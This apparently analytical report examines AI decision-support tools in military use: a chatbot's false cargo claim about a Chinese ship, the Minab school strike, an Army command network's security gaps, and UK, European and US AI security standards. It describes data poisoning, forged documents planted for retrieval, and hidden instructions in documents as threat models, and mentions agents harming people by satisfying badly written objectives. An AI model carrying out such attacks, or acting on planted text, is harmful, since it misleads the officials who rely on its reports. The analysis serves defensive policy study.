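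No one has explained the error itself, either. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination and writes that the chatbot made up its conclusion. The CNN extracts say only that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material". Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength steel, have both civilian and nuclear uses, so the chatbot may have read a real manifest entry such as "vacuum pumps" and wrongly inferred a weapons programme. Or it may have invented an entry, which would be easier to catch because anyone who opened the manifest would see that the entry wasn't there. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

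### How far to trust the account

The retellings disagree on several points, including where the analyst worked. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in Special Operations Command Pacific. Ynet places the analyst at Special Operations Command, the parent organisation, and reports that only the information came from the Pacific. The extracts on Slashdot mention just "a special operations command analyst", which could mean either. The difference affects which headquarters should have checked the report. In both versions, information from a Pacific command led to an operation in the Middle East, where US Central Command is responsible for American forces. The officers who had to act on the report may therefore have had no easy way to question its author.

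The Jerusalem Post says the analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but this is probably a misreading of CNN's article. CNN wrote that officials dug into a report "put together by a special operations command analyst" and found the problem, and a hasty reader could think the analyst found it. If the analyst had caught their own mistake, a safeguard would have worked, though late. In CNN's version, the analyst's check had failed and other people had to step in.

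Other differences are matters of emphasis. The summary line in The Straits Times says the analyst misidentified the cargo, while the article below it says the chatbot did. Both are defensible, since the chatbot made the error and the analyst put it into an official report. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) says the United States nearly attacked the ship. CNN's sources described a plan to intercept and board it, a hostile act but a much smaller one.

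The most dramatic details also have fewer than four sources. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and one other said that aircraft were in the air. Only one source said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The claim about war is a judgement about how China would have responded, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest.

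Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. None of the follow-up reports from the next few days includes an official confirmation or denial. The story appeared six days before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington for talks that were expected to cover AI, so people who wanted tighter rules had a reason to talk to reporters that week. Their account could still be accurate. The sequence they described needs no exotic technology, and every step resembles something that experiments or earlier reporting had already shown to be possible. It is reasonable to believe the outline but treat the details as uncertain.

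On this account, the ship case was an unprovoked failure. Nothing suggests that the analyst wanted a particular answer, as the deputy adviser does in the council example, or that anyone had tampered with the tool. If the analyst pasted secrets into an outside chatbot, there was also a security breach, though it didn't cause the error. If somebody had planted false information about the cargo, the case would be exploitation. CNN's sources blame the chatbot, but no account mentions anyone checking the material the chatbot used.

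An error rate can't be calculated from this case. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, but it doesn't say how many or how serious they were. Nobody outside the government knows how many reports analysts write with AI, and any count of errors would miss those that no one caught. The case does show that a chatbot's mistake can put aircraft in the air, which many scenarios had assumed without an example.

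### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southeastern Iran. The United States had classified the site as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports an estimated 120 children killed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, puts total deaths at more than 150. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible.

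In 2019, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. People reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody updated the database, and the imagery in use at the time of the strike was seven years old. Sources briefed on preliminary findings had earlier given CNN a similar account, Military Times reports. They said Central Command created the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

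The weakness was old. The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder also reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the central one, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. It adds that Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, described long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When a reporter asked about the flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both systems, did not address them directly, and its spokesperson pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

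Several rounds of review gave little protection because they all depended on the same record. The council example involved the same problem of shared errors, though the errors there came from a shared chatbot rather than an old photograph.

### What AI did and did not do there

AI came under suspicion immediately because the software was so prominent in the campaign. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, which helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. The accounts differ on how much the software proposed and how much it only helped to process. Neither outlet reports that AI suggested the school as a target.

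Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. The military compound in Minab would have been a "deliberate target", which planners choose in advance from a list built up over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers. At the time, the US mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally check each target again in the day or two before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for a computer comparison of old and new satellite images, which would probably have picked up the new walls and the separate entrance. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one.

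Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it even in Iranian business listings. This is plausible for a tool instructed to search the web for each target, but a tool that used only the official database would have repeated the error. The 2019 note shows that the information was already in the intelligence system, in software that didn't pass it on. Albergotti's argument is about how planners could have used AI and doesn't show how the AI they had would have performed.

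Human error and AI may both have played a part, since the software could have contributed without choosing the target. Albergotti describes Maven as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and although many teams work in parallel, each extra target takes up reviewers' time. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets within days, while human review was underfunded. If the pace led someone to skip a check that would have exposed the old data, AI was part of the cause. No published finding confirms or rules out that this happened.

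It is not known whether anyone properly vetted the target. In American doctrine, target vetting is an optional process that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, but it is not clear whether that review included vetting. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation.

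Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 the posts were hard to fill. This shortage casts doubt on the usual remedy of more human review, because requiring a trained targeting officer to check every target achieves little if the army has too few such officers. Software that proposes targets faster makes the shortage worse.

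On the known facts, Minab was an unprovoked failure of decision support in the broad sense, because software that gathers and presents information omitted the most important fact. The evidence does not establish that an AI error occurred or that AI was harmless, though writers have cited Minab for both claims.

Scenario writers can also learn from the Minab case, where the failure was less dramatic than in Airwars' fictional kill chain. Airwars blamed a mistranslated text and a three-minute review. In Minab, the analyst noticed the change about seven years before the strike, which left ample time to act on it, but two databases were not linked. An army could test for this failure in an afternoon by changing a record in one system and checking whether the change appears in the other.

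### The Army's prototype command network

No harm has been reported in the third case. The US Army is building a network called Next Generation Command and Control to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders and to give commanders current data for their decisions. The defence company Anduril leads the team behind an early prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners. In October 2025, Reuters reported that the office of the Army's chief technology officer had described the prototype as "very high risk" in an internal memo the month before.

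The memo described basic security failures. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need to know. The system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party software that had not been through the Army's security assessment. One of these applications had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 that still needed assessment. The memo warned that an adversary could probably gain lasting, undetected access.

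The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems, and the Army said it had since dealt with the deficiencies. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its platform. These answers are reasonable up to a point, because the prototype stage is the right time to find flaws and the memo suggests that somebody was looking for them.

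There is no known exploitation or misuse of this vulnerability. But a network without logs would have no record of the deputy adviser who rewords a request until the tool gives the wanted answer, a soldier who browsed secret files out of curiosity, or a foreign agent who used a stolen password. If a system keeps good logs and they show no intrusion, its owners have some reason to think there wasn't one, but without logs, the lack of evidence gives them almost no information about the period before the repair.

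The memo also shows how quickly the right assumptions about access can change. In the weeks before the Army restricted access to this prototype, an ordinary user could read and misuse everything on the command network. A scenario that gave an insider that much access would normally look unrealistic.

### Data as a military target

Neither the ship case nor the school strike required enemy interference. Emelia Probasco, who earlier reviewed the tools on sale with colleagues, thinks enemies will soon play a larger part. *The Data Is the Target* (Probasco and Bresnick, 19 November 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis based on large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. The article lists the United States, Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting advanced decision-support tools. The same strategy could have far-reaching effects on civilian uses of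 data.

An attacker gains more from corrupting a source when more decisions depend on it. In 2016, a forged entry in one intelligence database might have misled the few analysts who used it. If a single platform now draws on many sources and serves 100,000 users, one forgery could reach far more people, few of whom will see the original source.

This conflicts with the lesson of Minab. Linking the databases would have delivered the analyst's note to the people who chose the targets, but it would also deliver a forged note. Some targeting experts hope for automatic checks of each target against public services such as Google Maps, which could well have saved the school. Such checks would also give every army a reason to add fake schools to the map next to its missile depots, or to remove real ones in enemy territory and let the enemy take the blame for the strike. The Decoder describes a check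 that would only flag an anomaly for a person to review, so a fake school would do little more than delay the opposing army. The check still seems worth having, but it should only be able to raise doubts about a target, not remove them.

### Has an adversary corrupted one of these tools?

As of early December 2026, no adversary is publicly known to have changed a military or intelligence decision by corrupting a government's decision-support tool, though a few incidents come close.

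Schuler reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked actor who had used Claude to collect information on American naval forces. The actor built software that identified and tracked naval positions from public information. The resulting files included identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, searches for commercial satellite images, information about US military personnel and a list of websites that reveal naval movements. The actor also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals, communications equipment and industrial control systems.

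In this case, an adversary used a commercial model, against its supplier's rules, to build its own decision-support tool. The case is sometimes grouped with attacks on AI, but it is misuse of a commercial product, since the actor didn't attack Claude or any American tool. It also reverses the usual scenario, because here the American navy would have a motive to deceive the tool. That would be easy, since the tool tracks ships by their broadcast signals.

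Somebody has already faked such signals. In June 2021, USNI News reported that tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. The forger's identity is not publicly known, and no government has said that the false tracks misled one of its tools. The Pravda network that Hershkovitz describes has likewise placed false material where software may collect it, with no known effect on a minister or a commander. In both cases, the first steps of a planted-document scenario have happened in public, but nobody has shown that the later steps followed.

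How much comfort to take from this depends on how likely the public would be to hear of a successful attack. Let $p$ be the probability, before looking at the record, that an adversary has corrupted such a tool, and let $d$ be the probability that the public would know by now if it had happened. Given that nothing is public, the probability that it has happened is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose someone starts with a 50% estimate that an attack has occurred. If nine in ten attacks would become public, the lack of public reports should lower that estimate to about 9%. If only one in ten would, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

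The value of $d$ is probably low. The attacker won't announce the method because they want it to keep working. The victim doesn't want to reveal which tool failed or help the attacker learn what worked. Most importantly, the victim may not know there was an attack. A false claim from a planted document looks exactly like one the model invented, and an official who has read about hallucinations will probably first assume the model invented it.

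There is still some chance that an incident will become public. Governments sometimes publicise hostile operations to embarrass the country behind them, and AI companies now report some of the abuse they find, as Anthropic did with the Iran-linked actor. Officials also talk to reporters. But the ship case took months to come out, even though it involved armed personnel, aircraft and at least four people willing to discuss it. A forged line in a morning brief that led a minister to make a slightly worse decision would leave much less for anyone to report.

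The public record for 2026 contains two serious unprovoked failures in American military use and no confirmed exploitation. This is some evidence that ordinary errors are the more common problem, but it is weaker than it looks because the failures were easier to see. Journalists could establish without access to the targeting software that the missile had hit a school. Deliberate misuse by officials is probably the hardest to observe from outside, because an official who gets the wanted answer from a tool has no reason to report a fault.

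Agencies can improve on the public record by saving the material the tool retrieved for each answer and tracing every serious error back to its source. For the ship, that would mean finding the line in the manifest or the intercept that led to the claim about nuclear components, then asking where that line came from. If investigators stop once they learn that a chatbot was involved, they will record a successful forgery as an ordinary model error.

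## Policies and standards that followed the scenarios

Governments have started to write security rules for AI systems, and some of these rules address weaknesses that appear in the scenarios, such as poisoned data. The timing is weak evidence that the scenarios influenced the rules, because engineers were also publishing papers about the same weaknesses. Better evidence would be a statement from the people who wrote a rule that a scenario influenced them, or a passage that appeared in a scenario before it appeared in the rule. One American playbook meets that standard, since officials based it partly on table-top exercises. The British code and the European standard that grew out of it draw mainly on literature reviews, earlier guidelines and public comments.

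### From British research to a European standard

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the American cyber agency CISA published guidelines for building secure AI systems, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also commissioned research. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), by Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University, uses two literature reviews and interviews to map weaknesses at each stage of an AI system's life. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues screened about 18,000 publications and reviewed 415 closely. A third study, Mindgard's *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations*, matches published advice to reported attacks. The closest thing to a scenario in this material is the list of case studies in *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence*.

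In March 2024, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, CETaS, published *Towards Secure AI*. The study concludes that updating existing cyber security standards would solve many of the problems, although AI supply chains and generative AI raise new ones. It recommends that governments support the bodies that write international standards and make those standards accessible.

Two months later, the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* proposed a voluntary code with 12 principles that would become the basis of a global standard. According to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), 123 organisations and individuals replied, and 80% of the 116 who answered the main question supported the plan. DSIT chose to take the code to ETSI, a European standards body, because industry has a key role there, its standards are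 free and it usually works fast. CETaS had also envisaged free standards, but DSIT doesn't mention CETaS when it explains the choice, so the study may not have influenced it.

The UK government published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* in January 2025, with a thirteenth principle on disposing of old models and data. In April ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI (2025) counted 72 separate items in the specification that an organisation can track. On 8 December ETSI adopted a revised version as a European standard, EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. Companies and ministries are not required to follow it.

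The AI Standards Hub also reports that the British code was developed from the 2023 guidelines, and the European standard from the British code. None of these steps depended on a published scenario.

### How the wording changed

The code is voluntary, but in these documents "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the May 2024 draft, developers and operators "shall undertake modelling of the threats to a system". Beneath this requirement, the UK government quoted NCSC advice that such modelling could consider every possible output, including the worst cases, and the effects on users and wider society. The draft also required developers to write down "a list of adversarial motivations and possible attack routes".

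That list is the closest the British documents came to requiring a threat scenario. It would have covered the actor, the intent and the path, but not the human decision or its consequence. After the consultation, DSIT moved the provision into a separate implementation guide to keep the code from being "too prescriptive", even though 84% of the respondents who answered the question supported the principle it belonged to.

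Under the final text, reproduced in AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators must "analyse threats and manage security risks". Their threat modelling should cover attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and two ways of extracting private information about a model's training data. ETSI repeated these sentences word for word in a specification in April 2025 and in a standard adopted that December. The specification listed 21 outside works, including NIST's catalogue of attacks, as necessary for applying it, but in the standard the outside works are optional reading.

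Several other provisions that matter for decision-support tools also changed between the draft and the final code, and ETSI kept the new versions:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final code and both ETSI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Developers must list motives and attack routes | No such list |
| Public training data | Developers and data controllers must validate that it won't undermine security | Developers must record how they got it, where it came from and how the model uses it |
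| Over-reliance | Developers and operators should explain the tool's limitations, to protect against over-reliance | Operators must explain the limitations; over-reliance is not mentioned |
| Logs | Operators should log all inputs and outputs | Operators must log system and user actions |

The change on training data is probably an improvement. If 250 documents can poison a model trained on hundreds of billions of words, a developer can't guarantee that public data is clean. The final code acknowledges that people will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It recommends recording each page's web address and collection time, so that a developer who hears of a poisoned site can check whether the model was trained on it. In the Israeli memorandum on data poisoning, Hershkovitz later asked for similar records.

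But such records would not expose the forged freight record in the council's archive, because the tool reads that document but was not trained on it. The draft had a note about attackers who poison data that someone might later send to the model, which describes the forgery fairly well, but the note was later cut along with the list of motives. ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training data only. A separate requirement that systems withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs might still cover the freight record, but only if a developer reads it broadly.

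The final provision requires logging rather than recommending it, but an operator could comply by recording that the deputy adviser made six requests on Tuesday, without keeping the questions or the resulting drafts. Under the earlier recommendation, operators would have kept both, and investigating misuse was one of the stated purposes. The final provision mentions incident investigations but not misuse.

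Some requirements became more useful. Organisations that count human oversight as a safeguard must now design, verify and maintain technical measures that support it, so a ministry that relies on a reviewer would have to give that reviewer more than a place to sign. Developers and operators must also repeat their threat modelling whenever a setting changes. This could catch problems like the one in Touchent's game, where telling a model which language to reason in changed how often it launched nuclear weapons.

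### Scenarios without an attacker

Many respondents had asked for more detail. When DSIT asked whether the draft gave enough, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT calls the 45% a majority, which is true only if those who didn't know are excluded. DSIT then commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos, to write a guide.

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains each provision through four scenarios: an organisation that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, a company that detects fraud, a supplier of a large language model, and a small organisation that develops an open one. The users in these scenarios include a hospital, a local council, a law firm and a service that advises farmers on pests.

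These scenarios describe who is using which kind of AI and what that organisation could do to comply. Unlike the council example, they include nobody with a motive to attack and no official who makes a bad decision as a result. They make a long list of rules much easier to apply, but they can't expose a weakness that the rules don't cover.

Some of Sotiropoulos's advice would help an intelligence agency anyway. For chatbots that search an archive before answering, Sotiropoulos recommends logging the search terms and document numbers and keeping dated copies of smaller collections. An investigator could use those records to trace a false claim back to a forged document. Sotiropoulos also suggests that organisations require a finished threat model before approving a deployment, and says designers should encourage real decisions instead of "passive acceptance of AI recommendations".

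Other advice could mislead such an agency. In an example of how to set priorities, Sotiropoulos rates hidden instructions in documents, together with bias, as a high risk when a chatbot helps to recruit staff and a low risk when it summarises internal documents. That is reasonable for a company whose staff wrote most of its internal documents. A national security council's archive is also internal, but it holds foreign news and reports from other governments, some of which an adversary may have written. A fifth scenario, about a tool that summarises intelligence, would have shown why the risk depends more on where documents come from than on where an organisation keeps them.

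The guide also puts misuse of AI out of scope, although Sotiropoulos expects good security to reduce misuse by third parties. This follows the call for views, which covered cyber attacks on AI and left AI safety and attacks carried out with AI to other parts of government. The British approach therefore deals mostly with exploitation, out of the three kinds of failure. It touches on unprovoked failure through testing and monitoring, but does little to prevent misuse by an authorised official who wants a particular answer.

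### American exercises and American law

The link between exercises and the documents that followed is much clearer in the United States. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which CISA works with private companies, ran two table-top exercises on AI security incidents in 2024, the simulated attack in June and another in September. It published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. CISA says the two exercises, which involved about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries, informed the playbook.

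The playbook sets out what a company should tell CISA when it finds a weakness or suffers an attack, and how CISA will pass the information on. The exercises shaped the playbook, but everything in it is voluntary. It also covers only information shared between companies and the government, and a faulty intelligence summary might never leave a classified network.

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of its AI systems. The policy must address prompt injection, tampering with models, data leaks and attacks through suppliers, among other threats. The act also requires a security framework for companies that sell AI to the department, covering risks such as data poisoning and insider threats.

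Much of this statutory wording overlaps with both the scenarios and NIST's catalogue of attacks, but the catalogue is a likelier source for such technical terms. Statutes seldom record where their wording came from, so unless a committee report or sponsor's statement mentions an exercise, timing is the only link to the scenarios.

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. The request covered hidden instructions and poisoned models, and also agents that do harm without any attacker, for example by satisfying a badly written objective. In February the center announced an initiative to develop standards for agents. These steps could eventually matter a great deal for the Pentagon's Agent Network, but a request for information and a plan for voluntary standards don't require an agency to do anything.

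Other exercises have led to recommendations but, so far, no known rules. Officials in the RAND Europe sessions found that they had no agreed definition of an AI crisis. If a government now adopted one, it might well be acting on that finding, and saying so would help later researchers.

### Who decides what is misuse

The European standard advises developers and operators to tell users which uses are prohibited, but it does not specify who decides. If the developer and the operator disagree, a user could receive conflicting lists of prohibited uses.

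Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in this way in early 2026. The department wanted its contract for Claude to allow any lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military work but kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either, but that the law and the department's own policies should determine what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

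Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. Agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements and browsing, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Neither side gave way, and the Pentagon ended the contract and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

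The department has a serious argument, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander can't plan around software that might refuse a lawful order halfway through an operation. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a rule that permits everything lawful prevents misuse only as far as the law does. Davidson and colleagues' story of the president depends on that weakness.

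Scenario writers need to specify whose rules define misuse. For example, an analyst might ask a tool to build profiles of 10,000 citizens from purchased location data. If the purchase and the analysis are lawful, the Pentagon would treat this as authorised use, while Anthropic would treat it as misuse. A writer who simply calls the analyst a misuser is implicitly adopting Anthropic's position.

The dispute was also only partly about decision support. Neither of Anthropic's limits would stop a tool from ranking targets for a person to approve, and Claude reportedly did related work inside Maven. The surveillance limit is more relevant, because these tools gather and summarise data about people.

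### Why civilian rules stop short

The standard ETSI adopted excludes only systems that academics build purely for research, so defence ministries can apply it, though nothing requires them to.

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This applies whether a public agency or a private company runs the system. European lawmakers reasoned that national security is each member state's responsibility under the EU's treaties, and that international law is better suited to regulating warfare.

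The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lends its analysis tool to the police for ordinary criminal cases, that use falls under the act. A general-purpose model sold to civilians still falls under the act even if a ministry also buys it. But if the ministry builds a targeting tool on that model and uses the tool only for targeting, the act doesn't regulate the tool.

The U.S. Congress similarly exempted national security systems from the NIST security standards that most federal agencies have to follow for their other computer systems. A separate government committee sets the rules for national security systems, and it often borrows NIST's controls.

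There are good reasons for some of this. The ETSI standard requires organisations to publish a policy on how outsiders can report weaknesses, which is awkward for a tool whose existence is secret. An agency might also have to hide which sources a tool relies on. But secrecy is a much stronger reason to change who does the checks, for instance by using cleared inspectors, than to leave them out. Testing a tool before deployment, or logging what its users do, reveals nothing to an adversary.

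A ministry can still apply a civilian standard by writing it into its contracts. In the United States such a clause might not last, because the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that don't come from statute. The security policy that Congress ordered is harder to remove because it does come from statute.

### From scenarios to capabilities

The British and American rules mostly set duties for the people who build or run AI systems. They don't specify what a government must be able to do when those people fail. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this gap explains why scenarios have had so little effect. Many scenarios exist, they write, but "nothing aggregates them into statements of what government must be able to do".

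Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for the worst. Mengesha and colleagues think this works badly for AI because experts disagree widely about what will happen and when. They point out that influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet its plans did not account for spread by people without symptoms, which defined COVID-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than one in 100,000 a year. Mengesha and colleagues would instead have governments ask which abilities would be useful across many futures.

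Their method has three steps. First they build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations of answers. If several fit, they take the most severe. This lets readers see which differences the authors thought important, though it doesn't remove bias.

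Next, raters assess government capabilities against each scenario. A capability pairs an action with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. Raters ask whether the capability applies, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3, stating their reasons before their scores.

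Finally a government chooses a rule for setting priorities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it helps without doing too much damage:

$$\frac{\text{scenarios where it applies, effectiveness} \ge 2 \text{ and side effects} \le 2}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

As a hypothetical example, the ability to recall a false intelligence report would score 25% if it met all three conditions in 7 of 28 scenarios. Other rules count only capabilities that change the course of a crisis, or only those that nothing else can replace.

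The full table would cover 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs. Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves, so the results are tentative, as they acknowledge. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. When only decisive measures counted, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, while containing deployment rose to 32%.

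They suggest that a government could therefore start work before it has agreed on its attitude to risk. The pilot doesn't support this strongly, because the rules overlap. For instance, any scenario that counts under the strict "do-no-harm" rule also counts under no-regret, so the rankings are bound to agree to some extent.

All but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need work in advance, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. If a government had a 95% chance of having each one ready, and these chances were independent, it would have about a 54% chance of having all 12 ready.

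The best example of scenarios shaping a government document comes from the United States. According to Mengesha and colleagues, officials derived the 2007 Target Capabilities List from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of the 15 were about terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat. The scenarios also stayed fixed while the threats changed.

A year earlier, in September 2025, the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had approached the problem from the government's side in its report *Preparing for AI Security Incidents*. Mengesha and colleagues cite the report among work on emergency powers and drew on it for their list of actions. They say it covers one class of threat in depth and leaves out the others. They say the same of Wasil and colleagues' paper, a little unfairly, since it covered three different threats. The think tank's proposals have therefore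 influenced a research method, but that is still some way from influencing a rule.

Decision-support tools hardly feature in the pilot. The selection criteria favored crises with a clear trigger and the most severe cases, so an error like the one about the Chinese ship would probably not be included. The pilot's questions would still suit such cases well. They cover whether the harm was intended, whether the actor had authority and whether a person approved the action, which is enough to distinguish the deputy adviser, the foreign forger and the tool that confused two towns.

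Such a library would lead to fairly ordinary capabilities. A government would need to be able to recall a report from everyone who had read it, trace a claim to its first source and keep working for a week without the tool. It would also need a named office in charge, which Mengesha and colleagues recommend for every class of crisis. They add that allies can share such a library easily because it contains threat models and no intelligence.

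### Do such rules slow adoption?

In his memorandum, Hegseth argues against more rules on the grounds that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using imperfect AI. Armies also have to keep pace with their rivals. Some British respondents also found parts of the draft code too burdensome, though they were a small minority on each principle. DSIT dropped fixed deadlines, such as the requirement to review training material every six months.

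The usual reply is that security helps adoption, because people won't rely on tools they don't trust. DSIT makes this argument for businesses, and Reiner found distrust among operators of nuclear command systems, which is consistent with it. But the argument doesn't hold everywhere, since Pentagon staff adopted commercial chatbots very quickly.

Some of these rules cause more delay than others. Logging and recording sources take little time once a system is running. Testing each new model takes time and conflicts directly with the order to deliver models within 30 days of release.

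The value of that delay depends mainly on how often updates make the tool worse. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries a day and 5% contain a serious error. If a good update lowers the rate to 4%, delaying it for two weeks of testing would result in 140 avoidable errors. If a bad update raises the rate to 20% and users take two weeks to notice, it would add 2,100 errors. Testing that reliably caught bad updates would then reduce total errors if more than one update in 16 was bad. These numbers are invented, and faster testing or detection would change the result. An agency could estimate the real numbers from its own past updates if it has kept the logs.
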